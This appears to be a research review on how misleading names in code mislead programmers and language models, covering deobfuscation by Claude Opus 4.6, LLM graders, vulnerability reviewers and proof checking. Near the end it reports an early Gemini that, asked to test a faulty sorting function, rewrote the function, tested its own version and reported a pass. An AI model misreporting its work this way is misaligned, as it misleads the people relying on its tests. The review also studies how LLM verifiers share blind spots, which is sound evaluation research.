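Response times also suggest that some people noticed the false names and worked around them. With misleading names, the students' correct answers typically took longer than their wrong ones, while in most other versions the correct answers were faster. Students who answered quickly may have trusted the names. The models showed no such pattern on a separate set of 50 problems, where their reasoning with misleading names averaged 962 tokens before a correct answer and 1,014 before a wrong one. Misleading names also didn't consistently lower the models' confidence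 in their wrong answers. When misleading names replaced anonymous ones, average confidence in wrong answers fell on 26 problems and rose on 24.

Le and colleagues compare which programs people and models got wrong, but not their wrong answers, and two readers can fail on the same program for unrelated reasons. The number-sequence program outputs 927 for an input of 14, and only one of twelve students who saw the original or misleading names got it right. Most of the others gave a number close to the input, such as 12 or 15, or a small Fibonacci number. These look like guesses from people who found the calculation too long, and nothing about them suggests that the name `smoothArea` influenced them.

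Other comparisons leave the same gap. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of programmers' brain activity as they read confusing expressions, such as `3 + V1++`, which uses a variable and changes it in the same step. The signs of confusion tended to be stronger where the code was harder for the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to predict. But a misleading name is most dangerous when it doesn't confuse the reader, because someone who is sure that `replaceChars` replaces one piece of text with another has no reason to check the code.

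*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers weak evidence that models differ from people. It tried to predict which programs models would understand from traditional measures of code complexity, which software engineers designed with human readers in mind. The measures scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they don't predict human understanding well either. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* cites a study of 121 such measures, none of which was strongly related to how well people understood code.

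### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

Suppose a model and a human reviewer each miss 40 of 100 functions with misleading names. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about 16. If they make the same mistakes, they will both miss the same 40, and the reviewer will catch none of the functions the model missed. The existing studies don't show which case is closer to the truth.

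Le and colleagues see a benefit in models that struggle with the same code as developers, because developers should find the models' mistakes easier to understand and supervise. That may be true once someone suspects a mistake, but a reviewer who struggles with different code would be more useful for finding mistakes. Similar difficulty could even be a disadvantage, since the reviewer would be least reliable on the functions where the model most needs checking.

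A better test would give people and models the same misnamed functions and count how often both gave the same wrong answer. `replaceChars` would be a good starting point because its name suggests one particular mistake. Researchers would have to write new functions with the same kind of flaw, since models have probably seen the original and its documentation in training.

A test of how programmers and models handle misleading names should let them check their guesses. Shen and colleagues point out that professional programmers use documentation, web browsers and development tools as well as the code itself. Most of the experiments on people and models exclude these, so they measure what a reader concludes from the code alone. A programmer, or a model that can run code, could run `replaceChars` on "hello", "ho" and "jy", see "jelly" and know at once that the obvious reading was wrong.

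However, the tool has to test what the function does. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run, and giving models one reduced errors from undefined references by 87% in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026). A compiler can detect a missing function, but it will accept a call to `replaceChars` whether or not the caller understands what that function does.

A plausible name can also make checking seem unnecessary. One of Avidan and Feitelson's six functions, `repeat`, calls a Java function named `arraycopy`, and participants could read the documentation for `arraycopy`. Everyone who began with single-letter names read it, but none of the programmers who had the real names did. They still understood `repeat` correctly, but they might have skipped the documentation even if the names in `repeat` had been misleading.

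## Wrong names kept by a model that describes the code correctly

A model can describe code correctly and still write false names in it. This is harder to notice than a programmer wrongly saying that `replaceChars` swaps one piece of text for another, which a colleague can correct. Guzmán Lorenzo documented the problem in an April 2026 case study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had to turn scrambled programs back into readable ones.

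### False names beside correct comments

Websites send JavaScript programs to visitors' browsers, where anyone can read them, so some companies first scramble, or obfuscate, the code. The scrambled program behaves like the original but is very hard to follow. To deobfuscate it, a model has to work out its structure and rewrite it with readable names. Some names usually survive in an encoded form that the model can decode, but in the case study those names were false.

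One of the two programs draws a network of connected points. The points push one another apart, and a damping step slows them down until they settle. The false names included `attraction` for the repulsion and `amplification` for the damping. The other program finds a route across a grid using A*, a search method that estimates the remaining distance from each cell. The estimate was called `penalty`, and a cell's neighbours were called its `ancestors`.

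Opus 4.6 received each program in a single request and had no tools, so it could not run the code. False names survived in all 8 baseline runs on the network program and all 5 on the route finder. Guzmán Lorenzo also read the comments in 17 runs on the network program in which at least one false name had survived. In 15 of them, the comments described the true operation. This made-up example shows the pattern:

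```
// Repulsion: push the two points apart
const force = settings.attraction / (distance * distance);
```

The count of surviving names is more reliable than the count of correct comments. A script searched the model's code for the false names, and a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked 20 of the answers. Haiku agreed with the script on 17 and found `attraction` in the other three, which the script had missed. Only one judge assessed the comments, and that judge knew which names were false and what pattern the study was testing for. Guzmán Lorenzo also disclosed an interest as the owner of a website whose code contains false names of this kind.

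### Asking the model to check the names

The model kept false names in all 12 runs of four other prompts, three of which asked it to check the names. It took 52.6 seconds over these answers, compared with 36.6 for the ordinary request, so it probably did not just ignore the instruction. Twelve runs can't rule out a small benefit, because if the prompts removed the false names one time in ten, twelve failures in a row would still happen about 28% of the time. Warnings did slightly better in the renaming experiments by Shen and colleagues, narrowing the gap without closing it.

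In a small pilot, a new instance of Opus 4.6 was given the readable version, with its false names and correct comments, and told to verify each name. It flagged false names in two of three runs but never removed all of them from the code. Haiku 4.5 had the same results.

Yet in exploratory tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Opus 4.6 kept none of the false names in two programs that were readable from the start, one with four false names and the other with five. In the same series of tests, it kept all of the about ten false names in a scrambled program. The comparison is rough because the sessions were informal and each used its own set of names, but it suggests that the scrambling, or the job of undoing it, contributed to the model keeping false names.

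### Restoring a program or writing a new one

Changing the task made a much larger difference than asking for a check. Guzmán Lorenzo gave Opus 4.6 the network program five times with each of three instructions. For each instruction, the table shows how many of the five answers had each name somewhere in the code.

| Name | Deobfuscate | Rewrite with correct names | Write a fresh implementation |
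|---|---|---|---|
| `attraction` (false) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| `repulsion` (true) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| `amplification` (false) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| `damping` (true) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the model was told to write a fresh implementation, it kept the false names in 0% to 20% of its answers, depending on the name. Given the same instruction for the route finder, it kept none of them in any of its five answers.

Each instruction was run only five times, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If it made no difference whether the model was told to deobfuscate the code or write it afresh, all five answers containing `amplification` would come from the deobfuscation runs only once in 252 times. A script checked the network program for four formulas and four numerical settings, and the fresh versions kept them all, so the model had not avoided the false names by writing a different simulation.

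### Failing to apply knowledge or restoring what was there

One explanation is that the model understands the code but fails to use that understanding when it chooses names. Something similar happens outside programming. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time, but after a correct definition they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. Similarly, in code, GPT-4 explained the swap of `len` and `print` correctly but then used the names wrongly.

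The other explanation is that Opus 4.6 was doing what it was asked. Deobfuscating a program means recovering the original, and the decoded names look like the ones its programmers chose. Translators often do something similar when they leave a factual error in the text and correct it in a footnote. The usual way of scoring this kind of work also encourages keeping the original names. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three models could recover names that scrambling had erased from 51 Java projects, using the programmers' original names as the answer key. When Qwen suggested `getResource` for a function originally named `getURL`, the answer did not count as an exact recovery, although it suits the function. By that standard, if a programmer had mistakenly called a repulsive force `attraction`, the correct answer would be `attraction`.

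The fresh implementations rule out the possibility that Opus 4.6 can't turn its understanding into correct names. This case therefore differs from GPT-4o's failed rhymes, where the model was trying to produce what the task required. But the fresh implementations don't show why Opus 4.6 keeps the false names when it deobfuscates. A model that was faithfully restoring names would stop when asked for a new program, and so would a model that copies decoded names out of habit, if writing from scratch interrupts the copying. Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges that the new instruction changes several things at once, including how closely the answer has to follow the original and how much work renaming takes.

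The middle column of the table is harder to explain as faithful restoration. The model was told to use correct names and did so in every answer, but `attraction` also remained in four of the five. A programmer restoring a text would have dropped it. However, the script seems to have counted a name wherever it occurred in the code, so a comment such as `// formerly attraction` would count as the name surviving. That would also explain how `damping` could appear in all five deobfuscated versions alongside `amplification`. The raw answers are public, and a script that ignored comments could show how often the false names were still in use.

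Further tests used different false names, and the model kept unrelated words as often as plausible ones. It kept `combustion` as the name for the repulsion and `invoice` as the name for the route finder's distance estimate, each in 5 of 5 runs. These names are hardly plausible, so the model seems more likely to have copied them than to have been misled by them. But simple copying doesn't explain another result. When all the false names in the network program came from engineering, with `inductance` for the repulsion, the model replaced every one of them in all five runs.

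Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model assesses the names as a set and treats them as unreliable when they clearly belong together in some other field. The evidence is mixed. With names from finance, the model kept `yield` in 3 of 5 runs. With names from game development, it kept `velocity` in 6 of 8 runs and `acceleration` in none, which a single judgement about the whole set can't explain.

Restoration seems to explain the ordinary deobfuscation runs better, because it accounts for why absurd names survive and why the model drops false names when it writes something new. It doesn't explain the engineering names. A cleaner experiment would use two versions of one deobfuscation prompt, differing only in whether they say to keep every decoded name or to replace any name that misdescribes the code. If the model followed both instructions, it had been restoring names even though it could replace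 them. If it kept using false names under the second version, it was failing to apply the correct descriptions in its own comments.

### What a correct explanation leaves unchecked

Both explanations lead to the same problem for people who rely on the code. Suppose a reviewer asks the model what the line with `settings.attraction` does. The model correctly answers that it pushes points apart, and the reviewer approves the code. Months later, another programmer wants the points closer together and finds `attraction` in a settings file with no comments. Relying on the name, the programmer raises the value, and the points move further apart.

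Tests of how well models understand programs also often miss wrong names. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) had nine models reverse engineer two compiled programs without running them. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well as the best human analysts. A grader scored written reports against seven questions about each program. This is a sensible measure of understanding, but a model could get full marks and still leave false names throughout its code. A test of name recovery might not catch them either, because it treats the original names as correct.

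Nobody has measured how often names that a model has kept in this way mislead people. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It observed 48 people reverse engineering the same two programs, each with a language model's help on only one of them. The model could add function names, variable names and comments directly to the code. With its help, experts ended up with an average of 84 names, comments and similar labels instead of 54, and novices with 67 instead of 41.

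People who added more labels by hand tended to understand the program better, but there was no such relationship for labels the model added. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to an idea of what the function does, and that accepting a ready-made name skips this step. Alternatively, people who already understood the program may have found it easier to name things.

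Many of the model's names were also wrong. For 13 functions that implement standard algorithms, its names were right 85% of the time and people's were right 66% of the time. For the other 37 functions, the model was right 57% of the time and people 65%, but that difference could be due to chance. The compiled programs contained no planted names, so these errors are ordinary wrong guesses. The models dated from 2024 and 2025.

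Three participants in the study reported a buffer overflow that did not exist after the model suggested it, and each spent more than three times as long as average on that function. But novices gained understanding about twice as fast with the model as without it, so avoiding it altogether would slow them down.

Guzmán Lorenzo proposes having the model rewrite the program from scratch after deobfuscation. This should produce better names, but the new program may behave differently. The script confirmed that a few formulas and settings matched, which doesn't show that the two programs always behave alike. An analyst looking for a security hole needs the original behaviour, including its mistakes, which a rewrite might fix without the analyst noticing.

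A safer method would be to take only the names from the fresh version and apply them to the restored one by behaviour-preserving renaming. Another possibility is to replace every name in the restored code with an anonymous one, keep the comments, and ask the model to choose new names from the remaining code and comments. The case study tested neither method. Its results come from two programs and, apart from nine runs on Haiku 4.5, one model, so users would have to check whether either method works on their own code and model.

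## Language models as graders and reviewers of code

In the deobfuscation study, Guzmán Lorenzo had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check some of Opus 4.6's answers for false names. Programmers and researchers also use models as graders, reviewers and claim checkers. A grader decides whether a program does a given task, which is useful when nobody has written tests. A reviewer looks for faults in code. A claim checker decides whether a statement about code is true.

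Names can influence all of these decisions. Suppose the task is to return the most recent order from a list sorted by date, and someone submits this function:

```
def newest_order(orders):
    return remove_duplicates(orders)[-1]
```

Suppose a Python function called `newest_order` returns `remove_duplicates(orders)[-1]`, the last element of the list that `remove_duplicates` produces. A grader might pass the function because its name matches the task. A reviewer might find no fault because `remove_duplicates` sounds harmless. A claim checker might accept "this returns the newest order" because of either name. All three would be wrong if `remove_duplicates` returns the orders sorted by customer, since the last order in the list need not be the newest.

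### Random names and generous grades

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how graders respond to changes that don't affect what a program does. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 problems from a programming contest for beginners, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed all comments and then made one of six superficial changes:

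- a comment suggesting that an expert wrote the code
- a comment suggesting that a beginner wrote it
- a comment saying "correct code"
- comments that misdescribe what the code does
- an extra function that the program never calls
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable and parameter names

The graders were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all told to reason step by step. The changes affected all of them to some degree. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that each of four graders accepted as correct.

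| Grader | Original | Random names | False comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct programs accepted** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 87.3 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 84.3 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 | 73.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 | 50.0 | 24.5 |
| **Incorrect programs accepted** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 44.6 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5 | 48.2 | 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3 | 31.0 | 14.5 |
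| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5 | 18.1 | 7.0 |

Random names made these graders more generous, especially towards incorrect programs. Across all languages and models, renaming changed accuracy by an average of 4.3 points and made the grader more likely to accept programs in 80% of cases. Moon and colleagues also varied name length, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python programs. One-letter names made the model slightly harsher, while names of two or more letters made it more generous, and this effect grew with length, up to 48 letters.

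A random string contains no information about what a function does, so the graders can't have been relying on the names' meanings. Moon and colleagues suggest that long names may look sophisticated, which would make this an effect of style. Alternatively, random names may hide bugs, as single letters hid the faulty password check in Hofmeister and colleagues' example. That alone doesn't explain why longer strings had more effect, since two random letters are as uninformative as 48. However, long strings may also be harder to keep track of.

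The false comments better show what happens when a grader relies on a false description. They made every grader in the table reject more programs, including many correct ones. A misleading function name might well have the same effect, but the study renamed only variables and parameters.

In the matching test by Shen and colleagues, by contrast, uninformative names made models stricter. The two results are compatible if renaming mainly removes evidence, because a grader with less evidence also finds fewer faults. Renaming may therefore make a verifier too strict or too lenient, depending on the question it is asked.

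As a remedy, Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and judge each program against them, apparently working out the results itself without running any code. Random names still raised its acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 30% to 38%, and its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 72% to 67% with the new prompt. The prompt did help against false comments, which lowered its accuracy on correct programs by 3 points instead of 11.

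A larger model wasn't a reliable remedy either. False comments changed GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 21 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o-mini.

### Looking for vulnerabilities in renamed code

Models that check code for security faults are also sensitive to names, though the effect is often small. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) renamed the variables, methods (functions that belong to a class) and classes in a public set of more than 2,000 Java test cases, some vulnerable and some safe. Of the ten best models, seven scored lower after renaming, two scored the same and one scored slightly higher.

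The table shows five of them, with the original result before the renamed one. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were vulnerable, recall is the share of vulnerable cases that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.78, 0.75 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.87, 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.84 |
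| GPT-4o | 0.59, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.74, 0.69 |
| Deepcoder 14B | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.66 |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that renaming seems to have misled some of the models, but the scores don't separate the effect of a misleading new name from the loss of a helpful old one. GPT-4o also had little accuracy to lose. Its F1 on the renamed programs was 0.69, and a reviewer that flagged every case would score 0.67 if half the cases are vulnerable.

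The same researchers had GPT-4o explain warnings from a conventional security scanner. Even when a warning was a false alarm, the explanation implied that the code was vulnerable. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to explain the warnings, not to check them, but a programmer could easily take such an explanation as confirmation.

Names can also do harm before code is reviewed. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that names alone can steer coding agents toward writing insecure code.

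### Claims that depend on unseen code

A reviewer often sees only part of a program. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of its known fault, and asked whether the function's own code was enough to reach the right verdict. The model answered that it was not for 99 of the functions, and in 60% of those, the missing evidence was inside a function that the code called. These figures rest on one model's judgement, but they suggest that whether code is safe often depends on called functions whose definitions the reviewer has not been shown.

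A reviewer that can't see a function's code may guess what it does from its name. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that calls a function named `erealloc`. The name resembles `realloc`, a standard C function that resizes a block of memory and returns a null address (one that points nowhere) if it fails. GPT-4o saw the repaired version of the program and still reported a vulnerability, reasoning that `erealloc` might fail and the program would then try to write to a null address.

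`erealloc` ends the program when it fails, so the write never happens. It does this by calling `eprintf`, whose name suggests only that it prints something. A reader would have to open both functions to see that the program ends.

The opposite mistake is to overlook a failure that the name doesn't indicate. In an example from *VULPO* (2025), part of Linux calls `devm_kasprintf`, which can return a null pointer if memory runs out, and uses the result without checking it. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently classified such code as safe when given only the calling function. It detected the fault when the prompt also included the code of the functions involved.

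Supplying the definitions doesn't always work. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, asked an agent based on Google's Gemini whether two pieces of C++ code were equivalent. They differed in one condition:

```
if (session_input.has_value()) { ... }
if (!IsEmpty(session_input)) { ... }
```

The agent said yes, reasoning that functions with these names are conventionally opposites. The researchers then added the definitions. `has_value` checks whether the program has marked the input as present, while `IsEmpty` checks whether the message takes up zero bytes. An input that is present but zero bytes long therefore passes the top test and fails the bottom one. The agent again said the two were equivalent.

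This is the closest published case to a claim checker that relies on names over visible code. But it is a single example, and Sistla and colleagues didn't repeat it with anonymous names, so the cause could instead be careless reading of the definitions.

### How often a checker says it can't tell

Before the agent saw the missing code, the right answer was that equivalence depended on it. This is one of the three verdicts that follow from Liu and colleagues' definitions. No published test seems to count how often a model gives that answer when a claim depends on an undefined function or an unfamiliar library.

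Many tests don't let a model answer "not sure". The system in *Graph Is the Verifier*, for example, must label each function safe or vulnerable, although it can look up other code first. Li and colleagues mention an earlier test, VulnSage, that does accept "not sure". But a model can be unsure for many reasons, so counting those answers wouldn't show whether it had noticed an undefined function.

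Two studies of related questions, neither about code, give some reason for concern. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models do badly on questions with no definite answer. In an experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), the prompt contained a small table with one value marked as not supplied. The instructions said that a missing value was unknown, not false, and allowed the model to look it up with one call. One Qwen model noted that the missing value could change the result, then gave a firm answer without looking it up.

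Models may do better when asked directly what information is missing. *SecVulEval* (2025) asked models to list the outside information they would need to judge a function. Most focused on the functions it called, which is encouraging for the problem of guessing from names, but overlooked other things, such as the values passed to the function being judged. None mentioned the environment in which the program runs.

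Liu and Böhme (2026) argue in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* that a yes-or-no verdict on a single function is invalid, because the answer usually depends on how the rest of the program uses that function. Their system, CREED, has a model list the assumptions the programmer seems to have made and the conditions under which each would fail.

In one CREED example, a login function returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password, so that an attacker can't find out who has an account. But the function calls `hashPassword` only for known users, so the error may take longer to appear for them. CREED reports that this timing difference would defeat the programmer's purpose. The code of `hashPassword` isn't shown, so the finding depends on a guess that `hashPassword` takes a noticeable time to run. The guess was reasonable, since the login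 function had a known vulnerability of this kind, and a developer could check it by timing the two errors.

CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities. About one in eight of its findings matched a known vulnerability, and Liu and Böhme consider many of the others plausible. Users get a list of conditions to check, which takes more work than reading a verdict but lets them see the guesses.

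### Wrong explanations of repairs

Models that repair programs often explain what was wrong, and a developer may use the explanation to decide whether to accept the repair. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) had experienced programmers judge 1,756 such explanations from three repair systems and found that 69.3% were wrong. The systems used GPT-4o or CodeLlama 13B, so current models would probably do better.

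The researchers also built a detector, MetaReJ, that checks for contradictions. It makes variants of the faulty program, some with the same bug and some with a different one. For each variant, the repair model generates an explanation of how to fix it, then a yes-or-no answer on whether that explanation would also apply to the original program. The answer should be yes when the bug is the same and no when it is different. If more than half of the answers break this rule, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as wrong.

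In another version, Claude Opus 4.5 decided whether the new explanations applied to the original program. The table compares the two versions. "Caught" is the share of wrong explanations that the detector flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of correct explanations that it flagged.

| Repair system | Wrong explanations | Same model: caught | Same model: false alarms | Claude: caught | Claude: false alarms |
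|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 377 of 431 | 72% | 23% | 75% | 40% |
| ReInFix | 406 of 711 | 50% | 9% | 48% | 20% |
| MORepair | 434 of 614 | 70% | 28% | 79% | 40% |

Adding a different, much newer model caught few extra mistakes and caused many more false alarms. One reason may be that the method is meant to detect a model contradicting itself, which is different from two models disagreeing. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about adding a second model to this design, but it doesn't measure how often two models make the same mistake.

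MetaReJ can also miss an error that the model makes consistently, as Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge. A misleading name could cause such an error. If the name stayed the same in every variant and misled the model each time, MetaReJ might find no contradiction.

### When a second model adds little

A second model, like a human reviewer, is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Let p be each verifier's error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide, for instance because they all come from trusting the same names. Then:

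P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If each verifier judges 10% of claims wrongly, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Verifiers agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 94% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

As the correlation rises, the verifiers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A team that compared pairs of models only by how often they agreed would therefore choose the worst pair.

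Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. The five models in Churilov's study came from several companies, yet all of them invented some of the same package names.

Giving the second verifier the same code with anonymous names may help more than changing the model, because the two verifiers would no longer share a misleading clue. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini choose between two descriptions, anonymous names avoided nearly all of its extra mistakes. But the second verifier would also lose the help of accurate names, so some disagreements would be false alarms.

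### What running, reading and proving can settle

Running a program establishes what it did for one input under particular conditions. Testing `newest_order` on two customers with orders on different dates might be enough to expose the wrong sorting. A successful run is weaker evidence than a failed one. One of the repairs that Nguyen Tung and colleagues examined passed every available test, although both the repair and its explanation were wrong.

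The test also has to run the right code. The blog post *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* (2026) describes asking an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting function. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, tested its own version and reported that it had passed.

Reading a function's definition can show what it does for all inputs, provided the reader follows the operations and reads the other functions it calls. For `remove_duplicates`, a few lines may be enough to show whether it keeps the original order. The definition must also be the one the program uses, since a later import or a different library version could replace it. When the name and the code conflict, the reader has to go by the code, which the Gemini agent apparently failed to do with `has_value` and `IsEmpty`.

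A machine-checked proof can cover every input without anyone tracing the code by hand. The programmer writes a formal statement, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step towards it is valid. But the proof establishes only that formal statement, which usually contains names with definitions of their own. Suppose someone proves that `no_repeats(remove_duplicates(xs))` is true for every list `xs`, with this definition:

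```
def no_repeats(xs):
    return all(a != b for a, b in zip(xs, xs[1:]))
```

The definition compares each item only with the next one, so it accepts `["pear", "apple", "pear"]`. The theorem would therefore hold for a function that removes only adjacent duplicates. Even if the proof were valid, a reader who trusted the name `no_repeats` would wrongly believe that the theorem ruled out all repeats. With a correct definition, the theorem would still hold for a function that always returned an empty list, because it doesn't require the function to keep the other items.

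*Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* gives an extreme example, a proof that 1 + 1 = 3 in the proof assistant ACL2. The proof depends on a changed meaning of plus and on a feature that makes ACL2 trust the user's own code. The post also warns that a proof about a program may assume that the program eventually stops or be about a simplified copy of the software.

Formal checks of a model's reasoning have similar limits. Sistla and colleagues had a language model translate the agent's answers into formal statements, which a logic program then checked. The agent got 8 of 20 equivalence questions wrong, and the check caught 6 of those errors, including the one about `has_value` and `IsEmpty`. It caught that one because it treats functions with different names as different. By the same rule, it could miss a change in a function that kept its name. The check also rejected three correct answers, and the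 researchers left verifying that the formal statements matched the code for future work.

A person who relies on a proof can skip its steps but has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. One commenter on *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are the commenter's own and hopefully random.
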